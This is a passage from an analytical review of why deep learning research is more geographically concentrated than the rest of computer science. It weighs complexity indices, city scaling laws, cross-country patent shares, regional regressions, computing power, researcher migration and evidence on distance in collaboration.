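Detroit's score illustrates the main problem with the index. A car combines thousands of parts and many kinds of engineering, but the classes Detroit patents in will score low if many other American cities patent in them too. And if every pipe maker in the country moved to San José, pipe patents would score higher, although designing a pipe would take no more expertise. A single employer can also raise a small city's score. Rochester, Burlington in Vermont and Poughkeepsie in New York all scored above 60, and IBM had large sites in or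 near all three.

The index Balland and Rigby use measures how hard a kind of knowledge seems to be to produce, judging by which American cities produce it. They say it does not measure tacit knowledge, or how many pieces of knowledge an invention combines. Their maps cannot show that complexity causes concentration, because the index is calculated partly from concentration. A high score for deep learning would likewise partly mean that few cities do deep learning, which is the thing to be explained.

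### Citations within and between cities

Balland and Rigby also tested whether complex knowledge travels less easily. This test is less circular, because the index does not use citations.

They took patents with application dates in 1980, 1990 and 2000 and collected the citations these patents received over the next five years, leaving out citations by companies and inventors to their own patents. For 1980, this left 36,790 citations. For each citation, they randomly drew ten later patents that did not cite the earlier group and paired them with the earlier patents as controls. Real citations therefore made up one in eleven pairs (9.1%). They then estimated how the chance that a pair was a real citation varied with the earlier patent's complexity and with whether both patents came from the same metropolitan area. They allowed for the time between the patents and for how closely related the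 technologies were.

If complexity rises by K points, the estimated chance of a citation rises by

(0.00124 − 0.00122D) × K

where D is 0 for two patents from the same metropolitan area and 1 otherwise. Ten extra points of complexity add 1.24 percentage points within a metropolitan area, which is an increase of more than 13% on the average chance. Between metropolitan areas, they add 0.02 points, or practically nothing.

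Balland and Rigby estimate that complex patents get more citations from nearby than simple patents do, and about as many from far away. Local inventors have an advantage with complex knowledge, but distant inventors do not seem to avoid it. Balland and Rigby write in their abstract that complex patents are less likely than simple ones to receive citations from other metropolitan areas, which is a stronger claim than their estimates support.

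Concentration alone could produce some of the local advantage. Suppose a city has 5% of all patents but 20% of those in a complex class, and inventors cite only patents in their own class and ignore distance. For a patent from that city, 20% of real citations are local, compared with 5% of the randomly chosen controls. With ten controls for each real citation, real citations make up 0.20 / (0.20 + 10 × 0.05) of the local pairs, or 29%. For a simple class in which the city has only 5% of the patents, the figure is 9%. The complex class would appear to depend on proximity even though inventors ignored distance. Adjusting for related technologies removes some of this effect, but only to the extent that it identifies people who work on the same problems.

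### City size and team size

Balland, Jara-Figueroa and colleagues (2018), in *Complex Economic Activities Concentrate in Large Cities*, avoided the circularity by measuring complexity without any geographic information. For scientific fields, they used the average number of authors on a paper. For patents, they used how recently the patent office introduced the subclasses that a patent combines, assuming that newer knowledge is more complex. For industries and occupations, they used workers' years of education.

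They measured concentration in 353 American metropolitan areas with a scaling law:

y ~ x^β

Here x is a city's population and y is its output. If β is 1, a city with twice the population produces twice as much. If β is above 1, it produces more than twice as much.

For research papers, β was 1.54. Doubling the population therefore multiplies the number of papers by 2^1.54, or about 2.9. If a city of one million people publishes 1,000 papers, the law predicts about 2,900 for a city of two million, or 45% more per person.

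| Output | β | Effect of doubling the population | Change per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers, 1996–2008 | 1.54 | × 2.91 | +45% |
| Patents, 2000–2009 | 1.26 | × 2.39 | +20% |
| Economic output, 2015 | 1.11 | × 2.16 | +8% |
| Jobs, 2015 | 1.04 | × 2.06 | +3% |

Balland and colleagues then calculated β separately for each of 23 scientific fields and compared it with the field's average team size. The correlation was 0.72, so team size accounts for about half of the variation in β (0.72² = 0.52). With so few fields, the estimate is rough (the 95% confidence interval is about 0.44 to 0.87). But the correlations were similar for technologies (0.82), industries (0.70) and occupations (0.62), so the pattern is unlikely to be a fluke.

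The concentration of complex work may not be evidence that proximity matters, because fields with large teams often need expensive facilities as well. Balland and colleagues, for example, contrast neuroscience with the arts and humanities. A neuroscientist who needs patients and brain scanners will probably work near a large hospital, whether or not the team has to meet every day.

The history of patents is evidence against the idea that better communication has made location irrelevant. For the most complex quarter of patents, β rose from about 1.15 in 1870 to 1.55 by the 1930s and almost 1.8 in 2010. For the least complex quarter, it peaked in 1960 and then fell below 1.2. Doubling a city's population now goes with about 74% more of the most complex patents per person, but less than 15% more of the least complex ones. The gap between the two groups widened as computers and networks made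 it easier to work at a distance. However, *Winner Takes All?* (Chattergoon and Kerr, 2021) found that patenting outside software has been stable in most American cities, and suggests that the growing concentration of invention may be nearing its end.

Balland and colleagues also found that technologies concentrate in large cities during their heyday and spread out again as they mature. This is hard to reconcile with the life cycle explanation, which predicts the opposite order.

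β measures how strongly output rises with population, while Klinger and colleagues measured how concentrated a field is. A field can be concentrated in a place that is not especially large, so the two ideas do not directly contradict each other.

| | Large city 1 | Large city 2 | Small city 1 | Small city 2 | β | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field 1 | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% | 1 | 0.34 |
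| Field 2 | 64% | 4% | 16% | 16% | 0 | 0.46 |

Field 2 is more concentrated, but its β is zero because one large city produces far more than expected for its size and the other produces far less. Analysts usually estimate β by fitting a line to the logarithms of output and population, and on that scale these two differences cancel out. So even a well-established link between complexity and β would not guarantee a link between complexity and the top-10 share.

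### A peak at moderate complexity

Olav Sorenson, Jan Rivkin and Lee Fleming found in patent studies that closeness matters most at moderate complexity. They measured complexity by how much the parts of an invention depend on each other. According to Balland and Rigby, this measure is based on how hard it is to combine the patent subclasses involved, so it does not depend on geography.

*Complexity, networks and knowledge flow* (2006) compares citation rates between close and distant inventors, measuring closeness by collaboration, employer and location. The earlier *Informational Complexity and the Flow of Knowledge Across Social Boundaries* uses technology class instead of collaboration. In that earlier paper, the difference in citation rates between close and distant inventors was largest at intermediate complexity on all three measures.

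They treat building on an idea as a search in which someone starts with an imperfect copy and tries to fill in what is missing. A simplified version shows why there might be a peak. Suppose an invention works only if a copier gets every part right, and that a neighbour gets each part right 95% of the time and a distant inventor 80% of the time.

| Number of parts | Neighbour succeeds | Distant inventor succeeds | Difference in points |
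|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% | 15 |
| 5 | 77% | 33% | 45 |
| 9 | 63% | 13% | 50 |
| 20 | 36% | 1% | 35 |
| 50 | 8% | 0% | 8 |

The neighbour and someone farther away both usually succeed when the work has one part and nearly always fail when it has fifty. The difference between their chances is largest in between, but the ratio keeps growing, from 1.2 with one part to about 31 with twenty. The number of parts at which proximity matters most therefore depends on whether the analyst measures the neighbour's advantage as a difference or a ratio.

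This result may be consistent with Balland and Rigby's citation test. Their equation assumes that the local advantage changes at a constant rate as complexity increases, so the test could not have shown a peak.

### Countries that do not fit the pattern

The studies by Balland and his co-authors cover American cities, and the United States may be unusual. *Is Innovation (Increasingly) Concentrated in Large Cities?* (Fritsch and Wyrwich, 2020) compares patents in 14 countries from 2000 to 2014, using inventors' home addresses. It defines a large metropolitan area as one with more than 1.5 million people.

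| Large metropolitan areas, 2014 | Share of patents | Share of population | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 93.4% | 82.5% | 1.13 |
| United States | 83.1% | 62.9% | 1.32 |
| Japan | 73.4% | 46.9% | 1.56 |
| Czech Republic | 69.1% | 30.0% | 2.30 |
| Germany | 36.4% | 30.6% | 1.19 |
| Britain | 34.6% | 39.1% | 0.88 |
| Italy | 23.8% | 23.1% | 1.03 |

Fritsch and Wyrwich conclude that popular theories exaggerate the importance of large cities, and call South Korea and the United States extreme outliers. They also found no general trend towards concentration. In eight of the 13 countries with large areas, those areas' share of patents fell by more than 5%.

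The outlier label depends on ignoring where people live. Relative to population, South Korean patents are slightly less concentrated in large areas than German ones, and the American ratio is in the middle of the range. The United States does stand out in a comparison of each country's three most inventive large areas. In 2014 the American three had 5% of the country's population and 23% of its patents, a ratio of 4.6. Germany came next with 2.3. Yet the three largest American areas had slightly fewer patents than their population would predict, so the cities where American invention is concentrated are not simply the largest ones.

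Fritsch and Wyrwich also estimated β for each country with rural regions included. For 2008 to 2014 it was about 1.45 in the United States, 1.17 in Germany and 0.86 in Canada, where larger regions had fewer patents per person. Britain and Switzerland were also well below the American figure. But in the other nine countries β did not differ reliably from the American figure, so larger regions tend to patent more per person outside the United States too.

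Their results for individual inventors fit the proximity explanation least well. In the United States, doubling the number of inventors in a region was associated with 2% fewer patents per inventor, whereas there should be more if inventors work better with many others nearby. Only in Japan and South Korea did inventors clearly produce more patents each in regions with more inventors. Cities have more patents per person mainly because a larger share of their people are inventors.

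This objection relies on patents per inventor, which is not a good measure of productivity. Fritsch and Wyrwich divided each patent among its inventors, so the measure falls when people work in larger teams. Four inventors who each file a patent alone have one apiece. If the same four file three patents together, they have 0.75 apiece, even if the joint patents are far more valuable. Since complex work tends to need larger teams, the measure is biased against the places that do most of it. Fritsch and Wyrwich acknowledge that they could not compare the patents' quality, and they did not measure complexity.

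They also cite a contrary American result from the economist Enrico Moretti, who found in 2019 that inventors produce more patents when more people in *their own field* work nearby. That comparison is more relevant to the proximity explanation, because a deep learning researcher in a university town with two hundred colleagues in the field may be better placed than one in a huge city with five.

A country's history can matter as much as the complexity of the work in determining where innovation happens. In *Does Successful Innovation Require Large Urban Areas?* (2021), Fritsch and Wyrwich trace Germany's scattered innovation to centuries of political fragmentation, which left the country with many smaller centres and universities spread among them.

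Such differences between countries could widen the regional gap between deep learning and computer science even if complexity had no effect. Suppose that one country does 80% of its research in large cities, whatever the subject, and another does 35%. If each produces half of all computer science, large cities produce 57.5% of it. If the first country produces 65% of deep learning, large cities produce 64% of it. Deep learning then looks more urban than computer science, although it is no more urban than other subjects within either country. This could affect the real data, because Klinger and colleagues found that the United States and South Korea became more specialised in deep learning after 2012.

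### Whether deep learning is unusually complex

In the discussion section of their 2018 paper, Balland and colleagues list artificial intelligence among the complex activities that cluster in a few large cities, but they did not measure its complexity. Their correlations also compare very broad fields and treat all of computer science as one. A pattern across groups may not hold within them. For example, larger mammal species generally live longer, but large dogs die younger than small ones.

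Team size, their measure of complexity in science, gives little sign that deep learning is unusually complex. Deep learning papers on arXiv list an average of 1.754 institutions, compared with 1.705 for other papers. Even this small difference may disappear among papers from the same year, because the deep learning papers are on average more than two years newer and research teams have been growing in most fields. However, institution counts miss large teams within a single laboratory.

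The complexity of patents is measured by the newness of the knowledge they combine. Deep learning would score higher on this measure because its main methods spread so recently, but a new technique can be simple. The life cycle explanation is also based on newness, so a link between newness and concentration cannot show whether complexity or the life cycle is the right explanation.

Balland and Rigby's index is no more decisive. Computing classes score highly, but they cover much of computer science, not only deep learning. The American patent office had a separate class, 706, for artificial intelligence, and an analyst could compare its score with those of other computing classes. That score would still be based on geography, and patents from before 2011 would mostly cover older kinds of AI.

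Interdependence, the measure behind the moderate-complexity result, is the most promising one, and it may differ between kinds of deep learning. Software libraries let a researcher replace one part of a network without rebuilding the rest, which makes much everyday work less complex in this sense. When a very large model is trained, however, the data, the network's design and the hardware all constrain each other, and a mistake in one can waste months of work on the others. Complexity could therefore help explain why a few places build most of the leading models, while explaining little about ordinary papers, which make up most of the arXiv data. The cost of the hardware could also explain the concentration of leading models.

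A fairer test would compare subjects within computer science. For each arXiv category, an analyst could measure how varied the authors' earlier work is, and compare the categories' concentration using samples of the same size. If complexity explains the gap, categories with equally varied teams but little deep learning should be about as concentrated as deep learning. Robotics would be a good place to start, since robots combine mechanics, electronics and software.

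## Regional and national factors: research, industry, talent and computing power

Some places may lead in deep learning because they already had suitable researchers, companies, computers or government support. These advantages could concentrate research even if being near colleagues did not improve anyone's work. Klinger and colleagues used a regression to test two of them, related research and related industry. Evidence on the others comes mostly from national figures on people, money and equipment.

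None of these causes can explain the gap with computer science unless it helps deep learning more than other subjects. Suppose ten leading countries produce 55% of computer science papers, and some advantage raises their output by 25% in deep learning alone. Their share of deep learning is then

(0.55 × 1.25) / (0.55 × 1.25 + 0.45) = 60%

and the gap is five points. If the same advantage raised their output in every subject, both shares would be 60%. Research would be more concentrated, but there would be no gap. The advantage must also belong to places that are already large, because deep learning would spread out if small producers gained most.

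### Related research and industry in 451 regions

Klinger and colleagues used a regression to estimate how a region's relative comparative advantage (RCA) in deep learning after 2012 varied with several factors at once, mainly its research and industry before 2012. They included only the 451 regions in the top quarter for arXiv activity, because RCA is erratic in places with few papers.

The measure of related research is based on how often each arXiv category appears on the same papers as deep learning. Computer vision was the closest category. A region scores highly if it specialises in the categories closest to deep learning.

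To measure industry, they used CrunchBase, a commercial directory with 257,000 entries, mostly technology companies. They trained a program to predict a company's sector from its description, then ran it on the abstracts of arXiv papers and kept only predictions with a probability of at least 99%. The program placed deep learning papers mostly in data analytics, artificial intelligence and software, so regions that specialise in those sectors score highly. The matching relies on shared vocabulary and can make mistakes; the researchers noticed that it linked game theory with the gaming industry, for example.

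The regression also includes two combined factors. One multiplies related research by related industry, to test whether having both brings an extra benefit. The other multiplies related research by the total amount of technology industry, because a general purpose technology may help even industries with no obvious link to it. The remaining factors are the region's earlier deep learning RCA, its total arXiv activity and whether it is in China.

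| Factor | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning RCA before 2012 | 0.124 | 0.060 |
| Related research | −0.010 | 0.078 |
| Related industry | −0.154 | 0.072 |
| Related research × related industry | 0.245 | 0.094 |
| Related research × all technology industry | 0.205 | 0.068 |
| Total arXiv activity | −0.078 | 0.080 |
| Region is in China | 1.584 | 0.223 |

These figures come from the fullest model in the 2019 version, Model 4, which accounts for about a sixth of the variation between regions (R² = 0.166). Both combined factors have positive coefficients, roughly two and a half to three times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance alone. Klinger and colleagues take this as support for the idea that developers and users gain from being near each other. Their 2018 results were almost the same, with coefficients of 0.229 and 0.207.

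The coefficient for related industry alone is negative, but this does not mean that relevant companies hold research back. The model also includes related industry multiplied by related research, so the coefficient for industry alone applies only to a region whose related research is zero. The researchers rescaled their variables to a mean of zero but do not say whether they did so before or after multiplying. Zero could therefore mean an average amount of related research or none at all, and readers cannot tell from the table how much a typical region would gain from more companies.

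The published correlations suggest that the researchers multiplied the variables before rescaling them. The product of related research and related industry has a correlation of 0.64 with research and 0.63 with industry, although the two are almost uncorrelated with each other (−0.06). Multiplying the rescaled values would normally give a product with little relation to either. The order matters because the study draws a conclusion from the coefficient for related research, which is significant at 0.16 but drops to about zero when the combined factors enter the model. The researchers took the drop as a sign that related industry is important. But if they multiplied first, the new coefficient describes a region with no related industry, so it is weak evidence about research in ordinary regions.

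### How much the combination explains

The two combined factors raise the model's R² by only about two percentage points, from 0.147. Location in China has a correlation of 0.34 with later RCA, so by itself it could account for far more, about 12% of the variation (0.34² = 0.12). Most of the variation that the model explains is the difference between Chinese regions, which specialise more in deep learning, and other regions.

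The second combined factor also looks a lot like a measure of size. Its correlation with total arXiv activity is 0.84, while its correlation with related research, one of its two components, is almost zero (−0.05). When the researchers added it to the regression, the coefficient for total arXiv activity went from 0.094 to −0.078 and its standard error doubled. This often happens when two factors contain much of the same information, which makes it hard to separate their effects.

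The model has no separate factor for the total amount of technology industry. A region with many companies could therefore do better through the combined factor even if its related research made no difference, so part of the 0.205 may reflect an advantage of large regions. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge the strong correlations and report that removing some of the combined factors did not change their results significantly. Nesta has released the company data by year, industry and place, so another analyst could add the missing factor and check whether the combined factor still matters.

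If larger regions specialised more in deep learning, that could help explain the gap in concentration between deep learning and computer science. Before the second combined factor is added to the regression, regions with more arXiv activity specialise slightly more. An increase of one standard deviation in activity, on a logarithmic scale, is associated with an RCA about 0.09 standard deviations higher. The link is weak, but the regression gives California the same weight as the smallest of the 451 regions, so a few very large producers could create most of the gap and hardly affect the coefficient.

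### Why the link may not be causal

A region with a rich university might attract both vision researchers and software companies, and then be quick to buy graphics processors when deep learning took off. The presence of research and industry would then predict the region's success in deep learning even if neither had contributed to the other. To test whether the link is causal, Klinger and colleagues hoped to study outside shocks to local industry, such as changes in regulation. If a new law drove companies out of some regions for reasons unrelated to research, and deep learning then grew more slowly there, the case for industry's influence would be much stronger.

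The researchers measured industry before 2012, which avoided counting companies that came to a region because of its later success. But CrunchBase's descriptions may be newer than the companies. A company that started as an online shop in 2009 and turned to AI in 2015 could count as related industry from before 2012. Regions where deep learning later thrived would then appear to have had more related industry before 2012 than they did.

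The regression also adjusts poorly for earlier strength in deep learning. The collection has only about 1,000 deep learning papers from before 2012, an average of at most about two for each of the 451 regions, so the early RCAs are very noisy. The estimates for related research or industry may therefore include some of the effect of earlier strength.

To see whether deep learning was unusual, Klinger and colleagues ran the same regression for ten arXiv categories, using the research and industries related to each. The combination of research and industry mattered in computer vision and machine learning, but much less in data structures, networking and logic. They suggest that mature subjects need less coordination between developers and users. If they are right, and large producers tend to have both research and industry, the combination could help to explain the gap in concentration.

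But the comparison is not fully independent, because the computer vision and machine learning categories include much of the deep learning work and so partly repeat its result. Logic may also do badly because few companies in a business directory have much to do with it, which would make its industry measure mostly noise. The researchers also name information theory as an exception to their explanation. They mistakenly attribute this to the category being a catch-all. Information theory is a mature subject, so the exception counts against the idea that maturity explains the difference.

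In their 2018 and 2019 abstracts, the researchers also reported that China had an advantage even after they accounted for other factors, and suggested that data and supportive policies might explain it. They left this out of the 2021 abstract and emphasized supportive innovation ecosystems instead.

### Building on related topics

Countries also tend to enter subjects close to those they already work in, which economic geographers call the principle of relatedness. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 494,311 AI papers, treating two topics as related if the same people tended to write about both.

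They then compared three periods: the 1990s, the 2000s and 2010–2021. If a country had an RCA of 1 or less in a topic in one period and more than 1 in the next, they counted it as having entered the topic. To measure how well prepared a country was, they used

density = relatedness to topics the country specialises in ÷ relatedness to all topics

Suppose a topic has four neighbours, with relatedness of 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A country that specialises in only the first two has a density of (0.6 + 0.5) / 1.6, or 0.69, while one that specialises in only the other two has a density of 0.31. Zhou and colleagues found much higher densities for the topics that countries entered than for those they did not.

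The result fits the countries' different profiles. Japan specialises in robotics and manufacturing, France in mathematical topics, and China in computer vision and older statistical methods. Chinese vision researchers could switch to neural networks without moving office or finding new collaborators.

Relatedness could therefore make deep learning more geographically concentrated than computer science, even without any benefit from proximity. It could also help deep learning spread. Zhou and colleagues found that a core of common methods, such as classification and feature extraction, is closely related to topics throughout AI. Countries with quite different strengths would then each have a route into deep learning.

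Their test probably exaggerates how well relatedness predicts entry. They drew a single map of topics from all the years together, so the map includes the moves they use it to predict. If many Chinese researchers moved from image processing to object recognition after 2010, those moves would make the two topics look related, and the map would then make the moves look predictable. A map drawn only from authors' work in the 1990s would avoid this problem. Also, because each paper can belong partly to several topics, a burst of papers on one topic may raise a country's RCA in neighbouring topics.

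Zhou and colleagues also looked at highly cited papers, which they defined as the top 5% for their year by citations over five years. A paper was about four times as likely to reach this group when its topics fitted its country's strengths well (a score of about 0.6) as when they fitted badly (about 0.1). Local expertise is one possible reason. Another is that researchers in a country with many people in their field have more compatriots to cite their papers. Papers with international collaboration had 24% higher odds of being highly cited, so work across borders does not seem to be at a disadvantage, though stronger researchers may find foreign partners more easily.

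National borders also matter for inventions in general. *The geography of technological innovation dynamics* examines patents in metropolitan areas worldwide and finds that a city's next technologies can be predicted from those of similar cities, especially cities in the same country. The influence of borders was strong until about two decades ago and has slowly declined since. Cities in one country share laws, funding and usually a language, so some of the apparent effect of distance may be due to being in the same country.

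### Computing power

Deep learning needs far more computing power than logic or most theory, so unequal access to computing power could produce a gap in geographic concentration between the fields. In 2020 Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed called this unequal access the "compute divide" and argued that it favoured large companies and elite universities. This divide between organisations becomes geographic only if those with the most computing power are in a few places.

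The timing of deep learning's demand for computing power does not fit well with the original gap in geographic concentration between deep learning and computer science. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) includes estimates of the carbon emissions from training well-known models, which roughly indicate how much computing they needed.

| Model | Year | Estimated training emissions (tons of CO₂ equivalent) |
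|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 0.01 |
| VGG16 | 2014 | 0.31 |
| BERT-Large | 2018 | 2.60 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 72,816 |

Computing costs are unlikely to explain why deep learning was already more concentrated than computer science in 2009, though they may have added to the gap later. In 2012, an ordinary university could afford work on the scale of AlexNet, the image-recognition network built by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton. Training it produced about a hundredth of the emissions from one passenger's flight between New York and San Francisco. This figure is only a rough guide to the computing costs, because emissions also depend on the hardware and the power supply, and a laboratory runs many experiments for each one it publishes.

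Few organisations can now afford the largest models. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, reaching the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025. The United States has 5,427 data centres, compared with 529 in Germany, 523 in Britain and 449 in China. These counts include buildings of every size, so they are a poor guide to capacity.

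The number of data centres in a country is a poor guide to how many AI research papers it publishes. The United States has 12 times as many data centres as China but publishes less than half as many AI papers. Researchers can rent computers in another country, so what they can afford matters more than where the machines are. Computing power explains the American lead in notable models better than it explains the number of papers. Stanford HAI finds that American models generally use more computing power than Chinese ones, although several American companies no longer publish the figures.

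Access to computing could therefore make recent, expensive deep learning research more geographically concentrated than the rest of computer science. A study could test this by comparing deep learning papers that needed large clusters of chips with those that needed a single machine. If only the first group is more concentrated than the rest of computer science, cost is a more likely explanation than proximity.

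### Researchers and company hiring

Migration can concentrate research even if people do equally good work wherever they live. If a hundred researchers leave small countries for California, perhaps for the pay, a visa or a partner's job, and each writes as many papers as before, California's share of papers rises.

In 2025 the United States had 220,520 AI authors and inventors, 42% of the total for the 21 countries listed by Stanford HAI. India followed with 50,460 and Germany with 48,520. The counts come from the company Zeki, which identifies these people from their papers, datasets and models. Zeki's data leave out China, so they can't be used to measure how concentrated AI researchers are worldwide.

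Stanford HAI also reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, including a fall of 80% in the last year. The Next Web (2026) reported that 80% of the decline since 2017 came in the last year, but Stanford HAI's figures imply that about half did. If the number was 100 in 2017, it was 55 a year ago and is 11 now.

The chart with this claim shows net flow, which is arrivals minus departures, rather than the number of people who moved to the United States. The American net flow fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025, which could reflect fewer arrivals, more departures or both. For example, if arrivals stayed at 400, a rise in departures from 75 to 374 would produce about the same drop. More researchers still enter the country than leave it (Fortune, 2026).

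Even large changes in migration take years to alter a country's share of researchers. The chart uses 12-month rolling averages, so its figures are probably monthly. If so, the 2022 peak amounts to about 3,900 people a year, less than 2% of the American total in 2025. The recent fall came too late to affect the arXiv curves, which end in 2017. If the fall continues, it would tend to make AI research less concentrated in the United States, but China might gain some of what the United States loses.

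Migration would produce a gap only if deep learning researchers moved to the leading places more than other computer scientists do. This is plausible because companies have competed hard for deep learning researchers, but Stanford HAI has no comparable figures for the rest of computer science. Proximity may also cause migration, if people move to join strong groups. Following individual researchers would help separate the two. If proximity matters, those who join a large cluster should improve more than those who move to an equally well-funded laboratory with few others nearby.

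Company hiring has a less predictable effect on the arXiv figures. Klinger and colleagues left out multinational companies, so if companies recruit mostly in the leading regions, hiring makes those regions look smaller than they are. But Zhou and colleagues found that papers with company co-authors had 34% higher odds of being among the most cited 5%. Universities that work with companies therefore probably get more papers past the citation filter in the arXiv curves, and if those universities are mostly in leading places, the filter makes deep learning look more concentrated.

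New companies may draw researchers to a region or follow them there. Fortune reports that investors funded 1,953 new AI companies in the United States in 2025, more than ten times as many as in any other country. *Technological agglomerations and the emergence of artificial intelligence start-up ecosystems in Europe* (Vásquez, Sandulli and Gallego Martínez-Alcocer, 2026) argues that it is still poorly understood why AI start-ups locate where they do, and that the usual explanation, the benefits of clustering, needs further testing in the AI industry.

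### Data

Deep learning depends on data more than many other subjects, so access to data could in principle produce a gap. Klinger and colleagues suggest that large collections of images and other unstructured data may help explain China's strength in deep learning and computer vision.

This is less convincing for published research than for products. University researchers mostly train and compare their models on public datasets, which anyone can download. Companies have far more private data, but the arXiv curves leave out the largest ones, so this data would mainly affect the curves through universities that work with companies.

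Data may matter more now that developers have used much of the good public text. Stanford HAI describes companies turning to private sources, such as Amazon's 2025 agreement to license articles from the *New York Times*. A company can use licensed data in any of its offices, so licensing favours rich organisations more than particular cities. Careful selection can also make up for having less data. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model built on carefully filtered data, matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with about a ninetieth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

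### State policy and China

Government funding can concentrate deep learning research geographically. If a country that produces a lot of research funds deep learning more generously than other subjects, its share of deep learning research rises above its share of computer science research, even if researchers in the new laboratories have no contact with each other. General science funding would only make research as a whole more concentrated.

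Other factors being equal, a Chinese region's RCA was about 1.6 standard deviations higher than that of a region elsewhere (coefficient 1.584). The regression cannot show that policy is responsible, because the coefficient captures everything that Chinese regions have in common, including policy, data, universities and publishing habits. The published correlations also imply that only about 20 of the 451 regions were Chinese. Since those regions share a national government, they are closer to a single test of Chinese policy than to 20 separate ones.

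Of the subjects compared, mainly deep learning and computer vision showed a strong positive link between location in China and specialisation, so a general Chinese enthusiasm for arXiv cannot fully explain the pattern. Chinese vision researchers may still have been especially keen to post their papers there.

China's national AI plan came too late to explain the original finding. The government published it in July 2017, the last year the curves cover, and China already specialised in both computer vision and deep learning before 2012. Earlier support for engineering and computer vision may have mattered more.

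At the regional level, the correlation between being in China and specialising in deep learning rose from 0.11 before 2012 to 0.34 afterwards. This increase may overstate China's gain, because noise in the early measures of revealed comparative advantage (RCA) could have hidden an advantage that Chinese regions already had.

Recent investment figures also measure state support poorly. American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Fortune, 23 times China's $12.4 billion. The Next Web notes that such figures probably understate Chinese spending because they leave out government guidance funds, which channel state money into companies. The United States leads in private investment but not in papers, so private investment does not explain where most AI research takes place.

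Differences within China could provide a better test. If provinces began supporting AI in different years, and that support increased deep learning research, deep learning's share of each province's computer science papers should rise only after its programme starts. A rise in every subject would point to general research funding, and a rise before the programme started would suggest that governments had backed places that were already succeeding.

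## Evidence on distance in collaboration, citation and adoption

The regional and national figures show where research happens, but not whether distance hinders researchers. Better evidence comes from events that moved people closer together, or made them easier to reach, for reasons unrelated to their work. Most of this evidence concerns chemists and inventors, not deep learning researchers.

### Cheaper flights and neighbouring laboratories

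In *How Do Travel Costs Shape Collaboration?*, Catalini, Fons-Rosen and Gaulé (2020) studied 758 pairs of chemists at American universities at least 200 miles apart. They compared how many papers each pair wrote together before and after Southwest Airlines, a low-cost carrier, started flying between their cities, and allowed for general trends over the same years. Fares fell by 17% to 19% when Southwest arrived.

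Their model multiplies a pair's expected number of joint papers by e^b once Southwest arrives. The estimate of b is 0.505, which means a 66% increase in joint papers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 110%. Each pair wrote about 0.1 joint papers a year, so the increase is roughly one extra paper per pair every 15 years.

Cheaper travel very probably caused the increase. The number of joint papers had not been rising before Southwest arrived, and it did not increase on routes that the airline abandoned within two years. The main sample includes only chemists who wrote together at some point, but Catalini and colleagues got similar results when they added random pairs who never did.

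For mathematicians, b was 0.247, an increase of 28%. Chemists may gain more because they travel to use one another's equipment, and joint work that relied on specialised equipment did increase. But the difference between the two fields is about 1.5 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. If the difference is real, deep learning may be closer to mathematics than to chemistry, since a researcher can use a computer cluster from another continent.

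These results suggest that meeting in person helps, but they don't show that living nearby does, because the gains came from cheaper flights and nobody relocated. Strong scientists in weaker departments gained most, so cheap travel should help research spread out.

Sharing a building seems to have a larger effect. A Paris university moved its laboratories around between 1997 and 2014, and Christian Catalini estimated that becoming neighbours increased the chance of two laboratories collaborating by 3.5 times. However, Hunt, Cockburn and Bessen (2024) point out in *Is Distance from Innovation a Barrier to the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence?* that existing collaborations survived the moves. Proximity may therefore matter more for starting collaborations than for continuing them.

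### Inventors in large clusters

The American evidence for local spillovers that Fritsch and Wyrwich cite comes from *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2021), a study of 109,846 inventors. Its main estimate implies that an inventor produces about 5% more patents when the local cluster of inventors in the same field doubles (2^0.0676 = 1.048). Moretti also calculated that spreading each field's inventors evenly across cities would cut American patenting by 11%.

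One difficulty is that promising inventors may choose large clusters. Another is that a local subsidy may both attract inventors and increase patenting. Moretti checked for the first problem by following inventors who changed city. For the second, Moretti used an instrumental variable based on changes in the number of inventors in other cities. These changes shift cluster size but should not otherwise affect local patenting.

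In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, a comment on Moretti's paper, Wiebe (2026) showed that both checks contained mistakes. The analysis of movers did not use the change in cluster size that comes from moving. The code for the instrumental variable did not sort the data by city, so it subtracted one city's figure from another's instead of subtracting last year's figure from this year's. Once Wiebe corrected these mistakes, neither check showed a reliable effect. The *American Economic Review*, which published Moretti's paper, accepted the comment.

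Large clusters may still have an effect, because Wiebe notes that any errors in how the data record moves would make a real effect look smaller than it is. In *Moretti replication published in AER*, Wiebe reports that after other corrections, the link between cluster size and the number of patents is much stronger in large clusters than Moretti estimated. Patent quality, judged by citations, falls as clusters grow, whereas Moretti had found that it rises.

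The reversal in the quality estimate comes from a small constant that Moretti's code added to every citation count before taking logarithms. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the code added 0.00001. Going from no citations to one then raises the logarithm by 11.5, while going from 10 to 20 raises it by only 0.7. The estimate therefore depended mostly on whether there were any citations. If the code adds 1 instead, the two increases are about equal, and the estimated effect of cluster size becomes negative.

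A newer study, Murata and Nakajima's *Marshall meets Bartik* (2026), gives better support for local spillovers. It examined what happens when a top inventor moves into an American commuting zone, an area within which people live and work. Top inventors were the 5% with the most patents over the previous ten years. Some of them move to escape high state income taxes, so Murata and Nakajima used tax rates to predict how many would arrive in each zone. This let them isolate arrivals that local conditions had not caused.

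One extra arrival raised patenting by local inventors by 6%. Among local inventors who worked for a different employer and had never shared a patent with the newcomers, the increase was 4%. The smaller increase is close to what the spillover explanation predicts, because these inventors benefited without collaborating with the newcomers.

However, taxes may also cause executives and investors to move, and their money could raise patenting wherever they go. The study measures an area's total patents, so the increase could come partly from more people becoming inventors. It covers all technologies from 1977 to 2009, before the deep learning boom.

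### Teams in one city and teams in several

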